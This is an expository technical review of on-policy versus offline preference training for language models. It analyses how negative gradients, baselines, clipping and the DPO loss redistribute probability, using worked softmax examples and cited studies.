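# Negative gradients and mode-seeking objectives as explanations of the gains from on-policy preference training

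## The question, the training methods and the two properties in dispute

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. A developer starts with a model that already follows instructions, collects judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and trains the model to produce the better kind more often. Some methods use a fixed set of judged responses. Others have the model write new responses throughout training and learn from their scores. The second group tends to give better results but takes more time and computation, because generating text is slow and scoring it usually requires another model.

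The reason on-policy training should do better is not obvious. In most reinforcement learning (RL), a learner collects real rewards from its surroundings. Here, no human judges the new responses. They are scored by a reward model, which developers fit to the same human judgements that offline methods use directly. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches using the same preference data on four public datasets, and on-policy training generally did better at equal drift from the starting model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, pointed out that sampling from a model adds no information about what people prefer, and that passing the judgements through a reward model can only lose some. They also proved that the two approaches reach the same result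 if the optimiser is exact and the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions. The gap must therefore come from some way in which real training departs from these ideal conditions.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that RL differs from ordinary supervised training in two ways. The model trains on responses it generates itself, and the incorrect ones get a negative weight, which lowers their probability. Comparing the two methods as wholes cannot show which difference matters, because both change at once. The distinction matters in practice because, if the negative weight accounts for most of the gain, a developer can get most of the benefit from stored data and a suitable loss, without sampling from the model during training.

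### Policies, preference pairs and the training goal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This makes it a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the log-probability of example responses written by a person or another model. Preference training normally starts from an SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

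The data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To turn such pairs into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward $r$ and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

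Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. The probability that the higher-reward response is preferred is 73% when the rewards differ by one point and 88% when they differ by two. A reward model is a network that predicts $r$, and developers train it to maximize the probability of the recorded judgements. Some tasks don't need a reward model, such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and return a reward of 1 or 0.

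A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that chases its scores without limit will find them. The usual goal therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of distance. This KL-regularised goal has an exact solution:

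$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one point, the ideal policy makes the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

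Nearly all the methods below aim at this solution. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) observes that they would all reach it with data covering every response and unlimited computation. Neither condition holds in practice, so the choice of loss and data can affect the result.

Training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current version of the model, and *offline* when they come from a fixed set collected before training began. The distinction is not sharp, because most on-policy methods take a few update steps on each batch, so by the last step the responses come from a slightly older version of the model. Developers also use "on-policy" loosely for a stored dataset that the starting model helped to write. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers have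 split over whether to include the model's own responses in the stored pairs. The Tülu 3 project, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, supported including them. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. All three datasets are offline by the definitions used here.

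### Seven training methods

REINFORCE is the simplest of the RL methods. It samples a response from the current policy, scores it, and moves the parameters along the gradient of the response's log-probability, multiplied by the *advantage*. The advantage is the reward minus a *baseline*, such as the average reward in the batch. REINFORCE uses each sample for one update.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch for several updates. To limit how far these updates move the model, it tracks the ratio between a response's new and old probability, and stops raising or lowering the probability once that ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction. Its baseline comes from a second network that predicts the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word).

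Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor sampling. It rearranges the exact solution above so that the policy's own log-probabilities stand in for the reward, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the awkward constant $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a classification loss on stored pairs:

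$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)]\big), \qquad a(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $a(y)$ is the response's *log-ratio*, which is positive if the response is more likely under the current policy than under the reference policy.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the same difference of log-ratios as DPO, the *margin*, but its loss is the squared error between the margin and a fixed target. Widening the margin further always lowers the DPO loss a little, but it raises the IPO loss once the margin has passed the target.

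Best-of-N fine-tuning samples N responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it exactly as SFT would. (The same name also covers a trick for use after training, in which the model's weights stay as they are and the user simply receives the best of N attempts.)

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the responses and weights each one's log-probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This weight is always positive, so the model is still trained to imitate poor responses, but with a small weight.

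### What counts as a negative gradient

All seven methods share one template. For sampled or stored responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the update has the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i c_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

with a step size $\eta$ and a coefficient $c_i$ for each response. A method has a *negative gradient* if some of the $c_i$ are negative, so that the update works to lower the log-probability of those particular responses. If no coefficient ever falls below zero, the method is *positive-only*. Best-of-N uses 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. DPO gives the chosen response a positive coefficient and the rejected one a negative coefficient of the same size.

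In REINFORCE and its relatives the negative sign comes from the baseline. Suppose a model makes four attempts at an arithmetic problem and gets two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Subtracting it gives +0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one:

| | Raw reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO | RWR with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | 2.72 |
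| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The GRPO column divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which is also 0.5. If three answers were right and one wrong, mean subtraction would give each right answer +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. If all four were right, every coefficient would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

Using the raw rewards as coefficients is positive-only, while subtracting the mean makes some coefficients negative, yet on average the two push the parameters in the same direction. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over responses drawn from the policy itself, so subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise, a standard result that Lambert sets out. (Because the group mean includes each answer's own reward, subtracting it also shrinks the expected update, by a quarter in a group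 of four, but doesn't change its direction.) When training is strictly on-policy, a negative gradient of this kind can therefore help only through something other than the average direction, such as less noise in small batches or the effect of several updates on one batch. Stored responses come from some other distribution, so the cancellation fails and a negative coefficient changes the average direction of the update. A negative gradient is thus a rather different intervention in the two settings, and a finding from one may not carry over to the other.

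### The grid of methods

Tajwar and colleagues classify methods by whether they sample on-policy and whether they have a negative gradient. (They add a third property, whether a method takes more than one update from each fresh sample.) The grid below follows their classification, with GRPO and three further entries added:

| | With a negative gradient | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | REINFORCE with a baseline, PPO, GRPO, online DPO and IPO | Online best-of-N, online RWR, 1–0 REINFORCE |
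| **Offline** | DPO, IPO, SimPO | SFT on chosen responses, offline best-of-N, offline RWR |

Online DPO and IPO apply the usual pairwise loss to pairs of responses that the current model has just written and a reward model has ranked. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such methods between offline preference training and full RL. The other two additions, 1–0 REINFORCE and SimPO, come from Shenfeld and colleagues, who included a method from each of the four cells in a single experiment. Their 1–0 REINFORCE uses the raw rewards of the arithmetic example as coefficients. SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference policy.

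The offline positive-only cell is the baseline, showing how well a model does by imitating existing good responses. Comparing it with offline DPO on the same pairs measures what lowering the probability of rejected responses adds when no new responses are sampled. This comparison slightly favors DPO, because DPO also learns from the rejected responses, which SFT on the chosen ones does not use.

The on-policy positive-only cell separates the two explanations most sharply because it uses fresh responses without a negative gradient. If its scores come close to those of PPO or GRPO, the negative gradient was contributing little. If they are close to the lowest offline scores, fresh sampling was not enough without a negative gradient. The other on-policy cell contains the complete methods, which use both, and its results are informative only when compared with those of an adjacent cell. If PPO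 outperforms SFT, the cause remains unclear because the two methods differ in both sampling and the use of a negative gradient.

Even closely related methods can differ in more than one respect. PPO and online RWR, for instance, also differ in clipping and in the second network. The cleanest tests add or delete a single term in one loss. The two effects also need not be additive, since push-down might matter a lot on stored data and hardly at all on fresh data, or the reverse.

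### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that the negative gradient accounts for most of the advantage of on-policy training. The proposed mechanism is *mode-seeking*: lowering the probability of bad responses frees probability mass, which then concentrates on a few good responses instead of spreading over all of them. If so, removing the negative coefficients while the model keeps sampling new responses should lower performance most of the way to the offline positive-only level, and adding them to training on stored data should raise it most of the way to the on-policy level. Tajwar and colleagues supply the argument about modes but make a weaker claim. They found that on-policy sampling and the negative gradient each help, and that the two work best together.

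The rival explanation is that the gains come from fresh sampling. If so, removing the negative coefficients from on-policy training should reduce performance only slightly, and replacing stored responses with fresh ones should help whichever loss the developer uses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this explanation. An offline learner can learn only what its original dataset contains about the best policy. An on-policy learner improves a little on its first batch, so its second batch contains better responses and is more informative, and the gains compound.

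Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss on both sides of their main comparison and changed only the source of the responses. Both sides had a negative gradient, so its presence alone cannot explain the gap between them. It could explain the gap only if pushing down works better on responses that the model currently produces. The presence of a negative gradient could more plausibly explain the gap between RL and supervised imitation, because supervised imitation lacks one.

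Swamy and colleagues favour a third explanation, that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one, so a reward model learns from limited data what a policy trained directly on the preference pairs would miss. Which explanation is right may also depend on how improvement is measured. Some experiments measure the reward or win rate after training, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of its earlier ability a model kept, and the same property need not explain both.

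## Theory: where probability goes when one response is made less likely

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so an update that makes one response less likely must make at least one other more likely. A negative gradient specifies only which response to make less likely. Where the lost probability goes depends on the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities.

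### One step on a softmax

Suppose that a model has a separate adjustable score, or *logit*, $z_i$ for every possible response. Softmax gives response $i$ the probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the gradient of $\log p_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{if } i = k \\ -p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_k$ reduces logit $k$ by $\eta(1-p_k)$ and raises every other logit $i$ by $\eta p_i$. Among the other responses, the likelier ones get larger rises, so their probabilities increase relative to those of the less likely ones. Equal rises would leave the ratios between these probabilities unchanged.

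Take three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let $\eta = 1$, which is much larger than a real training step:

| Response pushed down | Changes to the logits of A, B, C | New p(A) | New p(B) | New p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| B | +0.6, −0.7, +0.1 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| A | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

When the update pushes C down, B's logit rises, but B still becomes less likely because A's logit rises twice as far. Pushing A down instead makes both B and C more likely, so the probability spreads out rather than concentrating on A.

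For small steps there is a simple test of which responses gain. *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out the general rule: a response gains if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. Putting the changes above into that rule gives, for every response $i$ other than $k$,

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i \Big(p_i + p_k - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples are the same response, which is 0.46 here. B and C have a combined probability of 0.4, which is below 0.46, so B loses probability when C is made less likely. If the rejected response alone has a probability above 0.46, every alternative gains.

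Phrases like "the freed probability" are a little misleading, because the rejected response may have had almost no probability to begin with. If a fourth response, D, has probability 0.0001, taken from C, and the same step pushes D down, A still rises from 0.60 to 0.68, while B falls to 0.25 and C to 0.07. The update raises A's logit by 0.6 however unlikely D is, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C.

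### Likely and unlikely rejected responses

Lowering the probability of a rejected response can therefore sharpen the distribution if the response was unlikely, or flatten it if the response was likely. Stored responses often come from another model or an older version of the policy, and the current policy may rarely produce them. Pushing down such rare responses concentrates probability on those the policy already favours. On-policy negatives are sampled from the current policy, and *ExPO* (2025) notes that they tend to have relatively high probability. Pushing them down tends to spread probability out.

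Repeated pushes widen the difference. Three pushes on C leave the distribution at about (0.89, 0.11, 0.001). Training on a stored dataset can keep pushing C down indefinitely, unless the loss itself weakens the pushes, because C stays in the data however unlikely it becomes. On-policy sampling limits this repetition, since a response that becomes rare is rarely sampled again. Without that limit, even pushing down A, which at first flattens the distribution, can end up concentrating it. A second push on A gives (0.23, 0.64, 0.13), which is more concentrated on B than the original distribution was on A.

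Raising a response has the opposite effect. One step that raises C gives about (0.41, 0.28, 0.31), with most of C's gain coming from A. Imitating unlikely stored responses therefore flattens the distribution, while a negative gradient on them sharpens it. This partly supports the mode-seeking explanation, but only for unlikely rejected responses. It also doesn't show that the responses gaining probability are good, because the calculation doesn't involve the reward. If A is a bad response, pushing down C makes A more common.

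### What shared parameters change

Real language models generate one token at a time, with a softmax over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of having a separate logit for each response. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the arithmetic above applies at each position. A long rejected response that is very unlikely as a whole can consist mostly of tokens that were likely where they appeared, so a single update that lowers its probability may flatten the distribution at some positions and sharpen it at others.

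The logits also come from shared weights, so a gradient step on one response directly changes the logits of others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the influence of one training example on another into three factors. The gap between prediction and target drives the update, softmax normalisation spreads it over the possible outputs, and the similarity between the network's representations of the two examples determines how much carries over. The toy example includes only the gap and the normalisation. With similarity added, making a rejected response less likely can also lower the probability of a chosen response that shares most of its wording, or change the answers to other prompts.

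Sharpening doesn't require a neural network or language. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced it in a setup with neither, and Ren and Sutherland measured it in language models. The effect over a whole training run is less certain. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn against extending the one-step result to losses that also raise the probability of other responses, because the two kinds of update interact as the model changes.

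### The zero-mean identity

So far each push has stood alone. On-policy training averages over many responses that the policy itself samples, and the proof that the gradient of the log-probability then averages to zero takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

This is why a baseline $c$ drops out of the expected update. The proof does not depend on how the network computes its probabilities, so it holds even when responses share parameters. It requires only that the responses come from the current policy and that $c$ does not depend on the sampled response.

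Suppose that B is the only correct answer, with reward 1, and that A and C have reward 0. The mean reward is 0.3. If training samples one response per update, with $\eta = 1$, the logits of A, B and C change as follows:

| Sampled response | Chance | Using the raw reward | Using the reward minus 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.12, +0.09, +0.03 |
| B (right) | 0.3 | −0.60, +0.70, −0.10 | −0.42, +0.49, −0.07 |
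| C (wrong) | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.18, +0.09, −0.27 |
| Average | | −0.18, +0.21, −0.03 | −0.18, +0.21, −0.03 |

With the raw reward, the update lowers the logits of wrong answers only through normalisation, whenever the correct answer, B, is sampled. On average, it lowers them by exactly as much as the update with the mean-centred reward. The two updates differ only in their noise, with a total variance of 0.18 for the raw reward and 0.07 for the mean-centred one. With exact averages and small steps, positive-only and mean-centred REINFORCE would therefore follow the same path. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of 1–0 REINFORCE with GRPO comes close to testing this.

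Deleting the negative terms from a mean-centred update differs slightly from using the raw reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) splits the update into its successes and failures, and shows that for rewards of 0 and 1 the two parts have equal total weight. Together with the zero-mean identity, this implies that the failures' share of the expected update equals the success rate. In the example that share is 30%, so removing the failures makes the expected update 30% smaller but leaves its direction unchanged. Across many prompts the overall direction does change, because the deletion reduces the update by the largest fraction on prompts that the model usually answers correctly. An experiment that deletes the negative terms therefore also lowers the effective learning rate, by different amounts for different prompts.

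### What a baseline changes on-policy besides the variance

Real training takes finite steps from a few samples, and each step changes what the policy samples next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, isolated this effect in a *bandit*, a problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of a few options and receives its reward, here 1, 0.7 or 0. They took the baseline that minimises variance and shifted it up or down by 0.5. Variance is quadratic in the baseline, so both shifts made the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one option, sometimes the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs moved towards the best option, though sometimes more slowly.

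When the baseline is low, almost every sampled option has a positive coefficient, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it chooses. It can then settle permanently on a poor option that it happened to sample early. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat a mediocre choice. Chung and colleagues also proved that in one three-option bandit, a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline can settle on the wrong option, while one trained with a noisier baseline between the best and second-best rewards always reaches the right one.

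*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows that if the probability of choosing anything other than the current favourite shrinks faster than $1/t$, where $t$ counts the updates, there is some chance that the policy never tries anything else again. Without a baseline, repeatedly sampling the same option makes the probability of the alternatives shrink exponentially. If the baseline is the policy's own average reward, that average approaches the favourite's reward as the favourite becomes more likely. The favourite's advantage therefore goes to zero, and the probability of the alternatives shrinks no faster than $1/t$. The policy eventually samples something better, the average rises above the favourite's reward, and the favourite's coefficient turns negative. Mei and colleagues proved that this version reaches the best option with probability one, although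 the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. Moving away from a worse option can still be slow, and it took about eight million updates in one simulation that began with 88% of the probability on the second-best of 20 options.

These results concern natural policy gradient, a relative of REINFORCE. In a bandit like this, it divides each update by the probability of the sampled option, so it makes very large updates on rare options. Chung and colleagues proved that ordinary REINFORCE reaches the best option in a two-option bandit, though in their simulations it could stay near the wrong one for a long time. The problem is also milder when rewards are only 0 and 1, because a positive-only method then ignores wrong answers and can over-commit only to the first right answer it finds. When rewards are graded and all positive, it also reinforces poor responses.

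Even so, negative gradients help in on-policy bandits by stopping the policy from concentrating too early, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that they help by making it concentrate. The finding agrees with the softmax calculation, where making a likely response less likely spreads probability across the others.

### Off-policy, the baseline changes the goal

The *behaviour policy*, $\mu$, is the distribution that produced the stored responses. If each response has its own logit, the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over stored responses is $\mu_i - \pi_i$ for logit $i$, which is zero for every logit only when the two policies agree. Subtracting a positive baseline from the reward therefore lowers the logits of responses that are more common in the data than under the current policy, whatever their reward.

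*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proved that a baseline $c$ adds the term $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ to the loss. A negative baseline therefore keeps the policy close to the data, while a positive one drives it away. The paper also showed that the loss of ordinary REINFORCE on stored data with negative rewards has no minimum. It falls without limit as the probability of any one stored bad response approaches zero, so training never stops pushing that probability down.

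TOPR weakens the update on a bad response as that response becomes less likely. It multiplies the update by $\pi/\mu$, capped at 1, where $\pi$ is the response's current probability and $\mu$ is its probability when it was sampled. If a bad response is now half as likely as when it was sampled, its update is halved. Updates on good responses are unchanged. On-policy sampling has a similar effect without this weighting, because the model samples a bad response less often as its probability falls.

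Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, generated 16 solutions to each training question and was then trained on them in a single pass, with rewards of +1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its output was degenerate. PPO soon stopped improving because most responses moved outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but ended substantially below TOPR. That gap is evidence that a negative gradient helps on stored data, but part of it may come from having less data to train on, since removing the wrong solutions removed roughly a third of the total.

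They then varied the baseline to change how much weight the correct solutions carried. Accuracy peaked when these solutions had about 10–20% of the total weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the stored data.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reached what looks like the opposite advice. They kept plain REINFORCE, without a taper, and worked out where it ends up for each baseline $V$ when every response has its own logit. If $V$ is below the average reward of the stored responses, $V^\mu$, training converges to

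$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V) - \tau,\; 0\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If $V$ equals $V^\mu$, all the probability generally goes to the single response with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$. Suppose that the data contain A, B and C in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and that their rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, for an average of 0.64. The formula then gives:

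| Baseline | Final p(A) | Final p(B) | Final p(C) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.469 | 0.375 | 0.156 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.85 |
| 0.64 (the average) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Raising the baseline helps at first, because it removes the worst response, but raising it further hurts. When the baseline reaches the average, the policy ends up putting all its probability on B, which isn't the best response but is three times as common in the data as C. If the developer then samples new responses from this policy, C will never appear. If the original responses had been sampled on-policy, the same baseline would not have changed the expected update.

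In language models, the collapse occurred where the theory predicted. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH dataset of high-school problems, with rewards of +1 and −1, and updated the model that generated the responses only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the mean reward as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were much more stable. Below the mean, training accuracy tended to rise as the baseline approached it, so the negative gradient was useful almost up to the point where it caused collapse. This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Le Roux and colleagues, who could give wrong answers far more weight because the taper limited how hard each update pushed down their probability.

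The gain from a lower baseline has been modest elsewhere. In an off-policy comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), Arnal and colleagues' method averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four benchmarks and lower on AMC23 and two years of AIME.

Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the coefficient of every stored response, good or bad. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, point out that this amounts to adding supervised fine-tuning on all the stored responses, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives a similar interpretation. Part of the benefit of a lower baseline may therefore come from staying close to the data rather than from better use of the good responses.

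Cao and colleagues also showed that, for the mean to be a safe baseline off-policy, the method must include the KL penalty in each response's reward, as $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, this quantity is the same for every response. Subtracting its mean therefore makes every coefficient zero, wherever the responses came from, and training leaves the policy unchanged. Their guarantee for finite data requires the stored responses to cover everything that any candidate policy might produce, which is a strong requirement. With a slightly lower baseline, the responses need to cover only one good policy.

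### Where clipping and normalisation break the identity

Practical methods rarely use the bare update. If a method multiplies each response's gradient by a weight $w(y)$, the on-policy average is no longer zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(y)\big]$$

Here $w(y)$ stays fixed while the policy changes. A baseline $c$ now contributes $-c$ times the right-hand side, which is zero only if the average weight doesn't depend on the policy, as when the weights are constant. A common weighting divides each response's gradient by the response's length. Subtracting a positive baseline then moves the policy towards a lower average of $1/\text{length}$, which generally means longer responses.

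PPO satisfies the identity on the first update after sampling because the policy has not yet changed. On later updates, the responses come from a slightly older policy. Multiplying by the ratio of new to old probability corrects for this exactly, but clipping removes part of the correction. Clipping stops different gradients for responses above and below the baseline, so moving the baseline changes which gradients are lost. For a simpler scheme that caps the ratio, Le Roux and colleagues calculated the remaining error and found that a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a similar failure in asynchronous training, where generation and learning run separately. Responses above and below the baseline can then have log-probabilities on different scales, so their contributions to the loss no longer balance.

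When rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the expected update for a single prompt but not its direction. With graded rewards and small groups, it can change the direction too, because the standard deviation depends on which responses were sampled. Even with rewards of 0 and 1, the division changes how much weight each prompt gets. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 0.3 for one that it solves a tenth of the time, so GRPO multiplies their updates by 2 and about 3.3. A difference in results between GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE could therefore come from this reweighting, even if the negative coefficients made no difference.

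## Theory: what the rejected response does in DPO and similar losses

The softmax examples so far pushed on one response at a time, whereas DPO always pushes on two. Let $a_w$ be the chosen response's log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)$, let $a_l$ be the rejected response's, and let $M = a_w - a_l$ be the margin. The DPO loss then shortens to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M)$$

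### The gradient and its fading weight

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference policy doesn't change during training, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The two responses share one weight, $\sigma(-\beta M)$, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair well. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at a margin $M$ of 10, 0.05 at 30 and 0.007 at 50. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and also tried it without the weight. On summarisation, the model trained that way ended up repeating a single word.

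Without the weight, the loss has no minimum, as with plain REINFORCE on stored bad responses. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, add that the push grows as the rejected response becomes less likely. For a single token, the push on the logit rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as the token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01. DPO never stops pushing either, but its progress slows sharply because the weight is close to $e^{-\beta M}$ once the margin $M$ is large. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the gradients that the weight multiplies stay the same size, each further 10 units of margin take about 2.7 times as many updates as the previous 10.

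The weight shrinks too slowly for pairs that are nearly identical. Mao and colleagues give the example of two arithmetic solutions that differ in one digit, where the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the reference policy gave both digits the same probability, the margin is only 2.8 and the weight is still 0.43, so DPO keeps pushing the two solutions apart almost as strongly as at the start.

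### Only the difference counts

The loss depends on $a_w$ and $a_l$ only through their difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, very different outcomes have the same loss:

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +10 | −20 | 30 | 0.049 |
| −10 | −40 | 30 | 0.049 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. Over a 200-token response, that makes each token about 5% less likely on average, so it doesn't necessarily ruin the text. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, for which the data contain no judgement. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability.

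The loss permits this outcome, but a simple softmax with one logit per response doesn't produce it from a single pair. Raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one each change all the other logits through normalisation, but those changes cancel exactly. The chosen logit rises, the rejected logit falls by the same amount, and the others stay put. Take the earlier responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let B be chosen and C rejected. Moving their logits by 1 gives 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. Pushing down C alone raised A to 0.71, but here A falls and B rises. The pair's update therefore lacks the sharpening effect of a negative gradient in this setting, which supports Wang and colleagues' warning about applying the single-push result to DPO. The chosen response can become less likely only if responses share parameters or pairs interfere with each other.

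### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when shared parameters have this effect. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so to first order

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

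where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far a change that raises one response also raises the other. The chosen response falls when this inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response rises when it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$. Both can't happen at once, because the margin always grows by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

Suppose that $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their inner product is 1.5. The chosen log-probability then changes by $-0.5C$ and the rejected one by $-2.5C$. The chosen log-probability can fall only if the two gradients overlap strongly and the rejected gradient is longer, and Yuan and colleagues often found that it was longer. A token's gradient grows as its probability falls, so this imbalance is probably worse for stored rejected responses that have low probability under the model than for responses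 it has just sampled.

The overlap comes largely from shared wording. Suppose two responses differ in one word and then continue identically, and the next token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one. The chosen response pushes that token's logit up by $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and the rejected response pushes it down by $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. If both positions use the same logit, the net effect is to lower it, even though the token also appears in the chosen response. At the differing word, the update raises the chosen word and lowers the rejected one as intended, but the effect of a long shared ending can outweigh this.

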